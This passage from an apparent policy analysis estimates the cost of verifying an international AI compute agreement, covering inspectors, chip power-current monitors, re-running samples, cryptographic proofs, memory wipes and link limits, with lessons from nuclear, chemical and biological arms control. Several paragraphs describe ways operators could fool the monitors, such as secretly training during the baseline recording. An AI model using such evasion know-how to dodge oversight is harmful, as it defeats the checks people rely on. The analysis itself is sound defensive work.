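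Suppose each filer represents one site, and each site has four inspectors on duty at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so each site would need about 20 inspectors, for a total of about 28,000. If each inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel and administration, the total is $7 billion a year. The annual cost of inspectors would therefore be about as much as the Plan A team expects to spend on the initial hardware.

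The cost of permanent inspectors is small relative to the construction cost of a large site, but not of a small one. Under these assumptions, twenty inspectors cost $5 million a year, which is about 0.01% of the construction cost of a one-gigawatt campus. At the same price per megawatt, a one-megawatt site would cost about $41 million to build, and the inspectors would cost 12% of that every year. A workable scheme would therefore have to use occasional visits or cameras at small sites, or move their chips to larger sites.

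The disclosure scheme that Dean and Larsen propose would cost much less, because it needs auditors rather than resident inspectors. Sarbanes-Oxley audits give a rough idea of the cost. If 20 AI companies each paid $4.36 million a year, the average first-year cost in the March 2005 survey, the total would be $87 million. The real cost could be much higher, because the companies would report every two weeks and the auditors would be new to the work, but even ten times as much would be under $1 billion.

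Automatic sensors could replace some inspectors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an inexpensive type, a coil around the power supply of an AI chip, by recording the chip's electric current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current when the chip was idle or doing inference, and the model raised an alarm when the pattern did not fit. Although it was fitted without examples of forbidden training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording in which training took place. Kimpson also tried five ways of disguising the training. In one, the chip switched back and forth between training and permitted work, and the monitor caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

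The coil sits outside the chip, so it takes none of the chip's computing power. If the coil and its electronics cost $100, they would add a quarter of a percent to the price of a $40,000 H100. False alarms could be a greater expense. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each took five minutes to investigate, the site would need about 95 people on duty at all times.

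Inspectors could avoid most of this work by ignoring isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. But they would still have to supervise the recordings that teach the monitor what permitted work looks like. Kimpson found that when a recording left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. When the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training with no sign of a fault. A company that often changes its software would therefore need new recordings, each supervised by an inspector.

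### Why lost speed can cost more than equipment

Each data centre buys monitoring devices only once, but performance overhead, the share of a chip's useful output lost to monitoring, continues for as long as the chip runs. If monitoring reduces each chip's output by 5%, the owner needs 1/0.95 times as many chips, or 5.3% more, to do the same work. For a one-gigawatt campus, this means another 53 megawatts of capacity, costing about $2.2 billion, plus the electricity to run it. Monitoring equipment priced at 1% of the campus's cost would add $410 million.

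The number of extra chips needed to make up for lost output rises faster than the loss. A 20% loss requires 25% more chips, and a 60% loss requires two and a half times as many. A reported "60% slowdown" could mean that output falls by 60% or that each job takes 60% longer. In the second case, output falls by only 37.5%, and the owner needs 60% more chips rather than 150% more.

**Encrypted and attested execution.** Some AI chips can already encrypt the data they exchange with the rest of the computer and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software they are running. Companies use these features to protect customers' data, so part of the cost would exist without any monitoring. Encryption slows the movement of data to and from the chip much more than it slows the arithmetic, so the overhead depends heavily on how much data the job moves.

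If, for example, encrypted transfers took four times as long as ordinary ones, a job that spends 1% of its time on transfers would take 3% longer, and one that spends 20% would take 60% longer. Large models that write long answers do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they receive, so they should lose little speed, while small models with short questions and answers should lose more. A test on one chip and model is therefore a poor guide to the average loss, especially since engineers can hide some of the delay by moving data while the chip is calculating.

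**Re-running a sample of the work.** Inspectors can catch a large lie by re-running a small random sample of a company's work. A company with a million H100s has 730 million chip-hours available in a month. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 of these, or roughly one in every 1,050. If inspectors re-run *n* randomly chosen chip-hours, the chance that they miss the forbidden run is (1 − 1/1,050)^*n*. Re-running 3,150 chip-hours lowers this chance to about 5% and uses less than a thousandth of one percent of the company's monthly compute.

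Even a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty would start to require approval, would need only about 315,000 checks for the same confidence. Those checks would use about 0.04% of the company's compute, or 0.4% if the inspectors' computers cost ten times as much to run. This assumes that the forbidden work is logged under a false description and that re-running any hour of it would reveal this. The checks would miss work on chips that are missing from the log, so designs of this kind also use taps. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the taps capture the evidence first, and inspectors then draw random samples from records that the company can no longer change.

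The more important concern is that making the work repeatable can slow it down. AI chips round off numbers at every step, and the order in which they add numbers can vary with how busy they are, so the same job can give slightly different results when run twice. Software can fix the order, but it may be slower. Two AI developers, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already train models with such software. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead and Thinking Machines reports 5%. Both companies accepted the loss for their own reasons, which is encouraging, but these figures may not hold for every developer's chips and models. Amodo's pilot uses a method that tolerates small differences, which could avoid much of the slowdown.

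Securing the site where inspectors re-run the work would also cost money. Physical isolation could limit leaks to about a thousand bits a second, probably for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would take about 250 years. But a clever training method can fit in a few pages, so it would leak much faster.

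**Cryptographic proofs.** A company could also prove what it ran without showing anyone the model. It publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model, and then computes a short mathematical proof that a given answer came from the model with that fingerprint. These proofs have been slow to compute. In small experiments with earlier tools, proving one step of a model's work took more than a million times as long as doing it.

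A new system called FlashProve has sharply reduced this overhead. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to pace AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the system can prove 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a single H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so an H100 running at 40% of its peak has enough arithmetic power to generate about 12,000 tokens a second. On this rough comparison, proving a token takes about a hundred times as much computing time as generating it.

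A hundredfold overhead would make it impractical to prove every answer, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a sample. Proving one token in 10,000 would take about 1% more compute. If a company produced a million tokens with an undeclared model, inspectors would sample about a hundred of them. The proofs would not show what else the chips had been doing, so inspectors would need another method, such as taps or power sensors, to account for the rest of the chips' time.

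**Wiping memory.** A memory wipe is meant to stop a rack from gradually building up the results of secret training. Inspectors have the rack overwrite its memory with data they can check, then let it reload only approved models. In an initial test by Amodo, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. At that speed, a weekly wipe would reduce the rack's output by a seventh, and a daily wipe would leave no time for work.

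Keeping the long-term storage outside the rack might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, which would lower the loss to 0.4% of output with weekly wipes and 3% with daily ones. Wiping has the least predictable overhead of the methods here because it depends so heavily on the speed of a procedure that barely works yet.

**Restricting links between chips.** Throttled links would still let chips answer users' questions but would delay the large updates that racks share during training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that this method measures only the amount and rate of communication, while taps usually collect the content too. Some of the equipment may already be in place. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its systems to make its models harder to steal.

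A rack that serves a language model may send and receive only a few megabytes a second, so a limit of ten megabytes a second would often be enough for it. A training update for a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte even in a compact format, and would take 28 hours to send under that limit. Developers can compress their updates and send them less often, but one rough calculation suggests that training a model of that size this way would still take ten times as long as normal. Nobody has tested the technique at the scale of the leading models.

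The overhead would be small for text and large for some other products. A high-definition video stream uses roughly 0.6 megabytes a second, so a rack limited to ten megabytes a second could send about 16 streams at once. Companies would also have to rewrite software that now spreads one user's request over several racks. The lost training would cost much more than either of these, but it belongs with the cost of limits on training.

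### What 0.1% to 20% would mean for four large companies

A rough total for one monitored data centre ranges from about 0.1% to 12%. The low figure covers taps at the edge, power sensors on some of the chips and a small amount of re-running. The high figure combines 1.5% for inner taps, 1% for physical isolation, 1% for computers to do the re-running, a 5% loss of speed from repeatable software and a 3% loss from daily memory wipes. About two-thirds of the high figure is lost speed. It could be too high, since inspectors might not need every method at once, or too low if the devices work badly.

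Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion between them on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to figures that Fortune published in October. Some of this is for warehouses, offices and other things unrelated to AI. The table applies four possible cost increases to the whole amount and compares the results with world output of $120 trillion.

| Increase in cost | Extra spending a year | Share of world output |
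|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.74 billion | 0.0006% |
| 1% | $7.4 billion | 0.006% |
| 5% | $37 billion | 0.03% |
| 20% | $148 billion | 0.12% |

The first two rows are the Plan A team's range for equipment. The 5% row is nacicankaya's upper limit for a practical tap system, and 20% is well above the high total for all the methods combined. Even a 20% increase on every dollar these companies invest would cost $148 billion, about an eighth of one percent of world output. That would still be serious for the companies, since it is more than Meta's whole investment budget for the year.

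The table covers only four American companies, so it omits Chinese developers, firms that rent out chips, and Oracle. Van Nieuwerburgh's total for five companies, including Oracle, is more than $800 billion. The table also omits running costs such as inspectors' wages. At $7 billion a year, these would add about as much as the 1% row.

The sums also value compute at its price, but it may be worth much more to its users. If prices rise by 20% and the four companies keep their budgets at $740 billion, they can buy a sixth less compute, or about $123 billion less at the old prices. If each dollar of that lost compute would have produced three dollars of output elsewhere in the economy, the loss is $370 billion, or 0.3% of world output. No one knows the right multiplier, and it could be far above three for a technology that transformed the economy.

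Growth in the industry would also raise the total. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American spending on AI data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP between 2025 and 2032. Raising the cost of that spending by 1% would take 0.04% of GDP a year, and raising it by 5% would take 0.18%. A 20% increase would take 0.7%, which is enough to matter to the whole American economy. The 1% figure for equipment would grow into a loss that large only if the equipment slowed the chips badly or cost many times what its designers expect.

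Plan A's limits carry another cost. Kokotajlo wants the two countries to destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that neither can use them to race ahead. If investors saw a 5% chance of collapse each year, the expected loss on a $41 billion campus would be about $2 billion a year, at least five times the one-off cost of its monitoring equipment. A monitoring agreement without that clause would not impose this cost.

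## Trade secrets under inspection

Monitoring could also expose AI companies' trade secrets. An inspector might learn a company's training methods or copy one of its models, and give either to a competitor. The company would then earn less from its research. Companies that expected frequent leaks would do less research, which would also hurt the people who would have used the results.

How much an inspector could learn depends on the method of monitoring. Counting chips reveals little more than the size of a data centre. A log of chip-hours also shows which projects use a lot of the company's computing power. Re-running the work exposes the most, because the inspector needs the company's code, its training data and the model's weights (its parameters). It can also expose customers' conversations. One H100 could produce very roughly 12,000 tokens a second with a model like Llama 4 Maverick,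 so a single chip-hour of customer service could contain more than 40,000 conversations of a thousand tokens each.

A leak costs the world economy less than it costs the company that loses the secret, because the rival who gets it gains and customers may get a cheaper product. The lasting damage comes from research that companies drop because it is no longer profitable. Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year on research, inspections raise the chance of a leak by one percentage point, and a leak halves what the research earns. Expected earnings then fall by 0.5%. If companies cut research in proportion, they spend $500 million less. If each dollar cut would have added five dollars to world output, the loss is $2.5 billion, or 0.002% of world output. Raising the chance of a leak by 20 points would bring the loss to $50 billion, or 0.04%. These inputs are all guesses, but they suggest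 that lost research would do much harm to the world economy only if leaks were very common or the research were extraordinarily valuable.

### Military secrets

Governments have a different reason to keep inspectors out, since evidence of compliance may also help the other side win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to agreements on weapons. In their model, one country could arm in secret and another wants to check on it. A deal requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it, but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

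If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first condition is:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the cheat gains by becoming newly armed instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

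With *p* at 10%, *S* at 5, *G* at 20 and *k* at 0.5, monitoring has to catch at least 22% of attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable (*G* = 40), monitoring has to catch at least 67%. If the access needed to catch more than 60% would reveal too many military secrets, a deal is possible in the first case, at any detection rate from 22% to 60%, but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. They argue it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which inspectors would have had to check.

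A trade secret matters in this model only if it changes the balance of military power. A stolen customer list, for example, would hurt a company without endangering its country. The problem is also milder where civilian firms own the sites and keep few other secrets there, as at many AI data centres. But an AI model that can break into computer systems is also a weapon, so its weights are both a commercial and a military secret. If a lead in AI would be decisive, *G* is very large and inspectors need to see a lot.

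*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI and adds that better AI could make the problem worse, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run in a set of records is also better at working out other secrets from them. Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

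### What happened to the nuclear industry

Industrial espionage was already a concern when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The treaty would require countries without nuclear weapons, but not those with them, to accept "safeguards", a system of records and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Several industrialised countries, including West Germany and Japan, thought this would put their companies at a disadvantage. According to von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), they complained that safeguards would cost their nuclear industries money, make espionage easier and expose confidential contracts.

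The United States and Britain responded by offering to accept inspectors themselves. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. These offers did not make leaks less likely, but they meant that American and British companies could face the same risk. The British agreement, which took effect in 1978, gives its purpose in the preamble as showing other countries that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage".

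In practice the burden stayed unequal. Inspecting every civil plant in the nuclear-weapon states would have been very expensive, so early plans called for a fifth to a third of the effort that would have required. Von Baeckmann reports that the IAEA never reached even that level. In 1986 its inspectors spent about 900 working days in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and about 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons. The agency did try to choose plants that mattered to international competition, such as a British plant that enriched uranium with centrifuges.

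The rules also protect industry. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which a committee of member states drafted in 1970 and 1971, the IAEA must keep commercial secrets confidential, ask for no more information than it needs and avoid hampering a country's economic development. A country can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also ask inspectors to measure the nuclear material entering and leaving a secret step in a process without studying the step itself. According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, the committee's provisions dispelled the industrial countries' fears "to a large extent".

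Inspectors also developed measurements that reveal very little. The British enrichment plant was supposed to make only low-enriched fuel for reactors, so inspectors mainly needed to know whether there was highly enriched uranium in the pipes. They worked out a "yes/no" test for it that disclosed nothing about the centrifuges' design.

There is little sign that safeguards put the industry at the predicted disadvantage, though nobody can say how much more it would have produced without them. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that developed those centrifuges, became one of the world's largest sellers of enriched uranium while under inspection. Its worst known leak came from A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Von Baeckmann's review mentions no theft by an inspector,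 but he worked for the IAEA, and companies don't always discover or report thefts.

The inspectorate is also cheap. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million of the 2026 operating budget of €436.1 million to nuclear verification. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations. That is at most about €57,000 per check and €130,000 per location, including headquarters and laboratories. Nuclear power stations generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, worth €135 billion at €50 a megawatt-hour, so the verification budget is about 0.13% of the industry's sales. These figures exclude governments' and plant operators' own costs.

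These figures are far below the $7 billion a year it would cost to keep four inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 1,400 data centres. The IAEA covers almost as many places for roughly $200 million because its inspectors are seldom there. They spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days for each place. The rest of the time, they rely on seals, cameras and accounts. An AI inspectorate could work similarly if it only had to confirm that chips had stayed where they were. Checking what the chips were computing would take more work, because an owner can change that in seconds.

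Governments are slow to pay even this amount. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

### How the chemical industry helped write its own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI monitoring, because its inspectors visit commercial plants whose products have both peaceful and military uses. For example, one chemical used in ballpoint ink can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, found that the chemical industry's main worry was the loss of trade secrets. Companies often compete on small differences in method, such as a better catalyst or a slightly different temperature, and a skilled engineer might work these out from pipes, gauges and labels.

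The industry nevertheless supported the treaty. The main American trade association, whose members owned more than 90% of the country's chemical capacity, began backing a ban in 1978. It did so because its members no longer made chemical weapons, it expected better rules if it helped write them, and it knew that opposing a ban would look terrible. In 1989 companies representing about 95% of world production met diplomats in Canberra, and an industry group then advised the negotiators regularly.

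In June 1991 the trade associations proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making weapons, so that foreign competitors would share the burden. The first plans had concentrated on plants that made the most sensitive chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The US government liked the proposal at first, then narrowed it to keep inspectors away from secret military sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting military secrets was "a much greater problem" in the talks than protecting commercial ones.

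Governments tested the procedures in more than 200 trial inspections before the treaty took effect. During one at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in 1990, the company asked one of its engineers, who did not know the plant, to act as a spy. By looking around and reading plant records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. He had two and a half days, no inspection work to do and less supervision than the rest of the team, so a real inspector would probably have learned less. Still, the test showed that the industry's fear was reasonable.

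According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the treaty's confidentiality annex is as binding as the main text. Inspectors may collect only the information they need, and must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job. Countries can reject individual inspectors in advance. Companies can cover equipment, and can ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and test only for chemicals that the treaty controls. If the result is unclear, inspectors may send a sample to an outside laboratory. A plant with a secret catalyst, for example, can offer samples of what enters and leaves the reactor instead of the mixture inside. Most plants receive no more than two routine inspections a year, each lasting one to four days.

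With these protections, the Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might only marginally increase a threat that companies already faced. It cited a survey in which eight of eleven chemical companies reported attempts to steal their secrets. They described 21 incidents and gave costs for six, which totaled $86.25 million. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of the incidents. A rival can bribe an employee much more easily than it can get a spy onto the right inspection team and into the right plant.

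Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1997, and no theft by an inspector has become a public scandal since. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a company often first suspects a theft when a competitor sells a cheaper product, and it may never trace the theft to an inspection. The inspectorate is also a target. In 2018 Dutch officials caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the wireless network at its headquarters in The Hague. The officers were probably seeking information about its investigations of chemical attacks, but a similar break-in at an AI inspectorate could expose several companies' secrets at once.

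The direct costs are small. The first American trial inspection cost the host company $10,000, or roughly $26,000 in today's money. The Defense Department estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for large plants with secret military work, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought might be too high. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) had pressed for 241, the normal number before the pandemic.

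The 210 industry inspections cost less than about €158,000 each on average. That figure divides all the verification money among them, though the money also pays for other work, such as checks on old weapons. Even if all 210 plants spent $1.1 million preparing, the top of the Defense Department's range in today's money, the total would be $231 million. That is less than 0.005% of the world's chemical sales, which exceed $5 trillion a year.

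The cost is low partly because inspections are rare. The Office of Technology Assessment expected more than 25,000 plants to be open to inspection. At 210 visits a year, the average plant would be inspected about once every 119 years, although the riskiest plants are visited far more often. An AI agreement that had to detect a training run lasting a few weeks would need much more frequent inspections of data centres, and each extra visit is another chance for trade secrets to leak.

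### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

Concern about trade secrets helped defeat one inspection scheme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the 218-page draft on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in a speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

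Mahley mainly objected that the inspections would not work. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory can be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, which often moved or changed. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. Mahley argued that chemical weapons were different because their ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment.

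The inspections would also have put secrets at risk. Mahley worried about American research on defences against germ weapons as well as about companies. In biology, even a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a market and the likely profit, and the layout of its equipment can show why it is efficient. Companies could have hidden these things from inspectors, but that might have looked suspicious. A rival could then have made a false accusation that the company could disprove only by giving up the secret.

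Accounts differ on how much the commercial argument mattered. Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies caused the decision. However, the industry had pressed for tight limits on what inspectors could see, and those limits gave officials more reason to doubt that inspections would catch anyone. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calls the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have failed even without the decision, because some countries wanted to weaken the convention.

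AI falls between the chemical and biological cases. Large data centres are fewer and easier to find than laboratories, so Mahley's main objection is weaker against an agreement that covers only large training runs. It would be much stronger under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which would fit in a small room. The commercial objection applies almost unchanged, because rivals can learn about a company's plans from how it divides its chips between research and customers, much as they can from a drug plant's capacity.

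### Why an AI model is easier to steal

Reactors and chemical plants contain nothing quite like a model's weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte in a compact format and fit on a thumb-sized drive. A thief who copies them has the whole product and can use it the same day, given enough chips to run it. Someone who steals a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuges, and Pakistan needed years to get its plant working even with Khan's help. The Monsanto engineer's notes would have shortened a competitor's research, but the competitor would still have needed a factory.

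The good safety record of nuclear and chemical inspections is weak evidence about any scheme that gives inspectors access to model weights. A nuclear or chemical inspector could do only limited damage in one visit, but an inspector who copied a model's weights could take the result of billions of dollars of research. If the model had military uses, the loss would also shift the balance of power, which would violate Coe and Vaynman's second condition.

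Newer models replace old ones quickly, so stolen weights lose much of their value within a year or two, which reduces the danger. Training methods may stay useful for longer, and they are small enough for an inspector to remember. More importantly, inspectors are only one group of possible thieves among many. AI companies already have to protect their weights from hackers, foreign spies and their own staff, and researchers who move to a competitor take their knowledge with them. Only the extra theft that monitoring causes should count against it. Plan A's security standard for data centres might even reduce theft overall, provided that the inspectors' own equipment didn't give thieves a new way in.

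### Showing inspectors less

Most recent designs for AI verification try to avoid showing inspectors any trade secrets. As in the yes/no test at the British enrichment plant, a device that both sides trust examines the sensitive material and gives the inspector only the answer.

Network taps that record only hashes, or fingerprints, of a company's messages would hide the content from inspectors. But inspectors would still see when each message passed and how large it was, and they might use this to estimate how many customers the company has or when it starts a big training run. Daley's warning about better analysis applies most directly here. Hashing is an old and reliable technique, and the difficulty is building taps for AI data centres that neither side can secretly alter.

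Inspectors must at some point check fingerprints against real work, which they could do by re-running samples inside a small, guarded computing site that releases only a pass or a fail for each one. Checking 3,150 chip-hours, with one result for each, would give inspectors 3,150 bits, about as much information as 400 characters of text and far too little to smuggle out a model. A dishonest checking program could try to leak a short secret by reporting false failures, but each failure would start a dispute, so the company would soon notice.

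This protection works only if the site releases nothing else. Someone could hide a transmitter in the equipment, or send signals by varying how much power it draws. Baker and colleagues list necessary parts that are still undeveloped, including tamper-proof enclosures, small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and tests for code written to fool the re-run. They also list a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, since neither country would trust a chip that the other could have altered.

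**Protected chips.** The encryption and attestation features already in some AI chips could do part of this work without a separate site. This design is the most widely available, but it also depends the most on trusting the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector would have to rely on an American-designed chip, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among this design's severe security problems.

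Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest secrecy because the inspector never sees the weights. The inspector also needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. FlashProve has made these proofs practical for small samples of a finished model's answers, but it doesn't prove how the company trained the model, which inspectors would most want to know under a limit on training.

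All of these designs slow computing somewhat or require extra equipment, and none has yet had to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they relied on published research and 18 interviews with experts rather than tests of a complete system. For now, an agreement that only counted and located chips would put few secrets at risk, but one that checked training runs in detail would have to either settle for weaker evidence or give inspectors more access than companies and governments are likely to accept.

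## Customer checks, licences and delay

An agreement that only required chips to be counted and located could still be expensive if companies had to wait for permission to buy, move or switch them on. A $40,000 H100 that sits in a warehouse for a month loses about 3% of its value, or $1,200, and interest at 6% adds about $200. The total of $1,400 is 14 times the cost of a $100 power sensor.

### What a late opening costs

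The most detailed public estimate of the cost of delay is in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The paper models a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening it a year late would cost the owner $543 million, more than 5% of that value. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less, $441 million.

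The model covers twelve years of operation, plus a final value of eight times the average yearly operating profit. The owner fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 chips, rents each one out for $10 an hour at first, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The site reaches full capacity a year after it opens. The owner pays for the site out of profits and discounts future income by about 6% a year. The results average two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas generators.

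Most of the estimated cost seems to come from the 6% discount rate. At that rate, a one-year delay lowers $10 billion of value by 5.7%, or $566 million, which is close to the model's estimate. In the model, therefore, a delay mainly postpones a good investment. The model assumes that a late data centre will also buy its chips later, and that those chips will be about as profitable as chips bought on time. If profits on AI computing fall over the next few years, a late opening will cost more than estimated.

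In the model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, or about $59 million a month, while a one-year delay costs about $45 million a month. At those rates, a one-month delay would cost roughly $45–59 million. A one-week delay would cost roughly $10–14 million, or about 0.1% of the data centre's value.

Scaling down like this can give an estimate that is too high or too low. The model discounts income a year at a time, so an extra month that pushes the chip purchase into the next year can appear to raise the data centre's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this an artefact, and it explains why a year's delay does not cost twice as much as six months. A three-month wait for a licence may also cost nothing, because the average American project takes about two years from approval to first operation and the builders may still be at work when the licence arrives.

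A delay costs much more if the chips are already in place. A 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a week's wait at that point loses up to $46 million of income, three to four times the scaled figure. The owner could recover part of this by using the chips a little longer at the end of their lives, but by then they may earn only tens of millions a month. A delay can also cause sudden damage if it runs past a deadline in a loan agreement and the lenders renegotiate or pull out.

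The paper also argues that a company that opens late falls behind its rivals in building better models. This seriously harms the company but benefits its rivals. If an international agreement delayed every developer by a month, none would fall behind the others, and the harm to the world would be a month's delay in the benefits of AI.

### Scanning every shipping container

The United States once ordered a check on every shipping container bound for its ports but found that it could not carry it out. After the attacks of September 2001, officials feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in a container. In 2007 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security until July 2012 to have all these containers scanned at foreign ports before they were loaded. Each would pass a radiation detector and an X-ray or gamma-ray machine.

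US customs officers already checked every arriving container for radiation, which is quick, but imaged only the 5% or so that they judged high-risk. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* put the cost of that imaging at about $1.3 billion over ten years. Scanning and imaging every US-bound container at all 453 foreign ports that load them would cost $22–32 billion. Using only the 121 busiest ports would cut this to $12–22 billion.

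The two systems cost about the same per container. If 12 million containers arrive each year and that number grows by 2.5% annually, the existing system would image about 6.7 million of them over ten years, at roughly $190 each. The full programme would cost $150–220 per container. Its total cost is about 20 times larger because it images 20 times as many containers, most of them harmless. CBO added that other countries might demand the same of American exports, which could roughly double the total, whereas an AI agreement between rivals would require checks on both sides from the start.

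These figures cover equipment and staff but not the cost of slower trade. In 2009 Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the customs agency had done no cost-benefit analysis that counted economic costs, including those outside the United States. In *Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013), the economists David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimated that each extra day in transit burdens goods as much as a tariff of 0.6–2.1%. On a container holding $50,000 of goods, that is $300–1,050 a day, which is more than the scan costs. If scanning delayed all 12 million containers by one day, the delay would cost $3.6–12.6 billion a year, compared with $2–3 billion for the scanning.

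In a pilot programme, scanning every container proved feasible at quiet ports such as Qasim in Pakistan, but the results raised serious doubts about cost and delay at large ones, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Scanning for Common Sense*, which opposed the mandate. GAO reported that officials never sustained a scanning rate above 5% at the larger ports in the pilot. One difficulty is that containers at a big port often move straight from one ship to another without passing through a gate where a scanner could stand.

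In May 2012 the Homeland Security secretary, Janet Napolitano, postponed the deadline by two years. She warned Congress of a "significant and negative impact on trade capacity and the flow of cargo", according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, who strongly opposed the mandate, extended the deadline again in 2014, and a third extension followed in 2016. The requirement was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026, under *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, but no government has put it fully into effect. The predicted harm to trade never happened because officials gave up the check first. This is good evidence that a universal check can fail when it has to stop every item at a busy point, though only weak evidence of how bad the harm would have been.

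Checking a sample chosen by risk avoids much of this. Imaging 5% of containers at random would find a single hidden weapon one time in twenty. If officers instead image the 5% they find most suspicious, and those include half of all hidden weapons, they would find it one time in two for the same money. But smugglers may learn what looks suspicious, so inspectors also need some random checks. Smugglers can also send the weapon by truck or private yacht, which CBO noted none of its options would address. Undeclared data centres would leave a similar gap in AI monitoring.

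Sampling is better at detecting large training runs than bombs in shipping containers. A bomb can be in just one of 12 million containers, but a large run uses so many chip-hours that re-running a tiny sample of the computation should detect it without delaying any work.

### Checking every bank customer

Anti-money-laundering rules are the largest existing system of customer checks. Banks have to identify their customers, watch their payments and report anything suspicious to the government. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, estimated that fighting financial crime cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023, or about 0.2% of world output. The figure comes from a survey of financial firms and includes other work, such as enforcing sanctions. The company also benefits from making compliance look expensive, and banks would check many customers anyway to protect themselves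 from fraud.

Congress's auditors found lower figures when they examined eleven ordinary banks for a 2020 report. Compliance with the main American anti-money-laundering law accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

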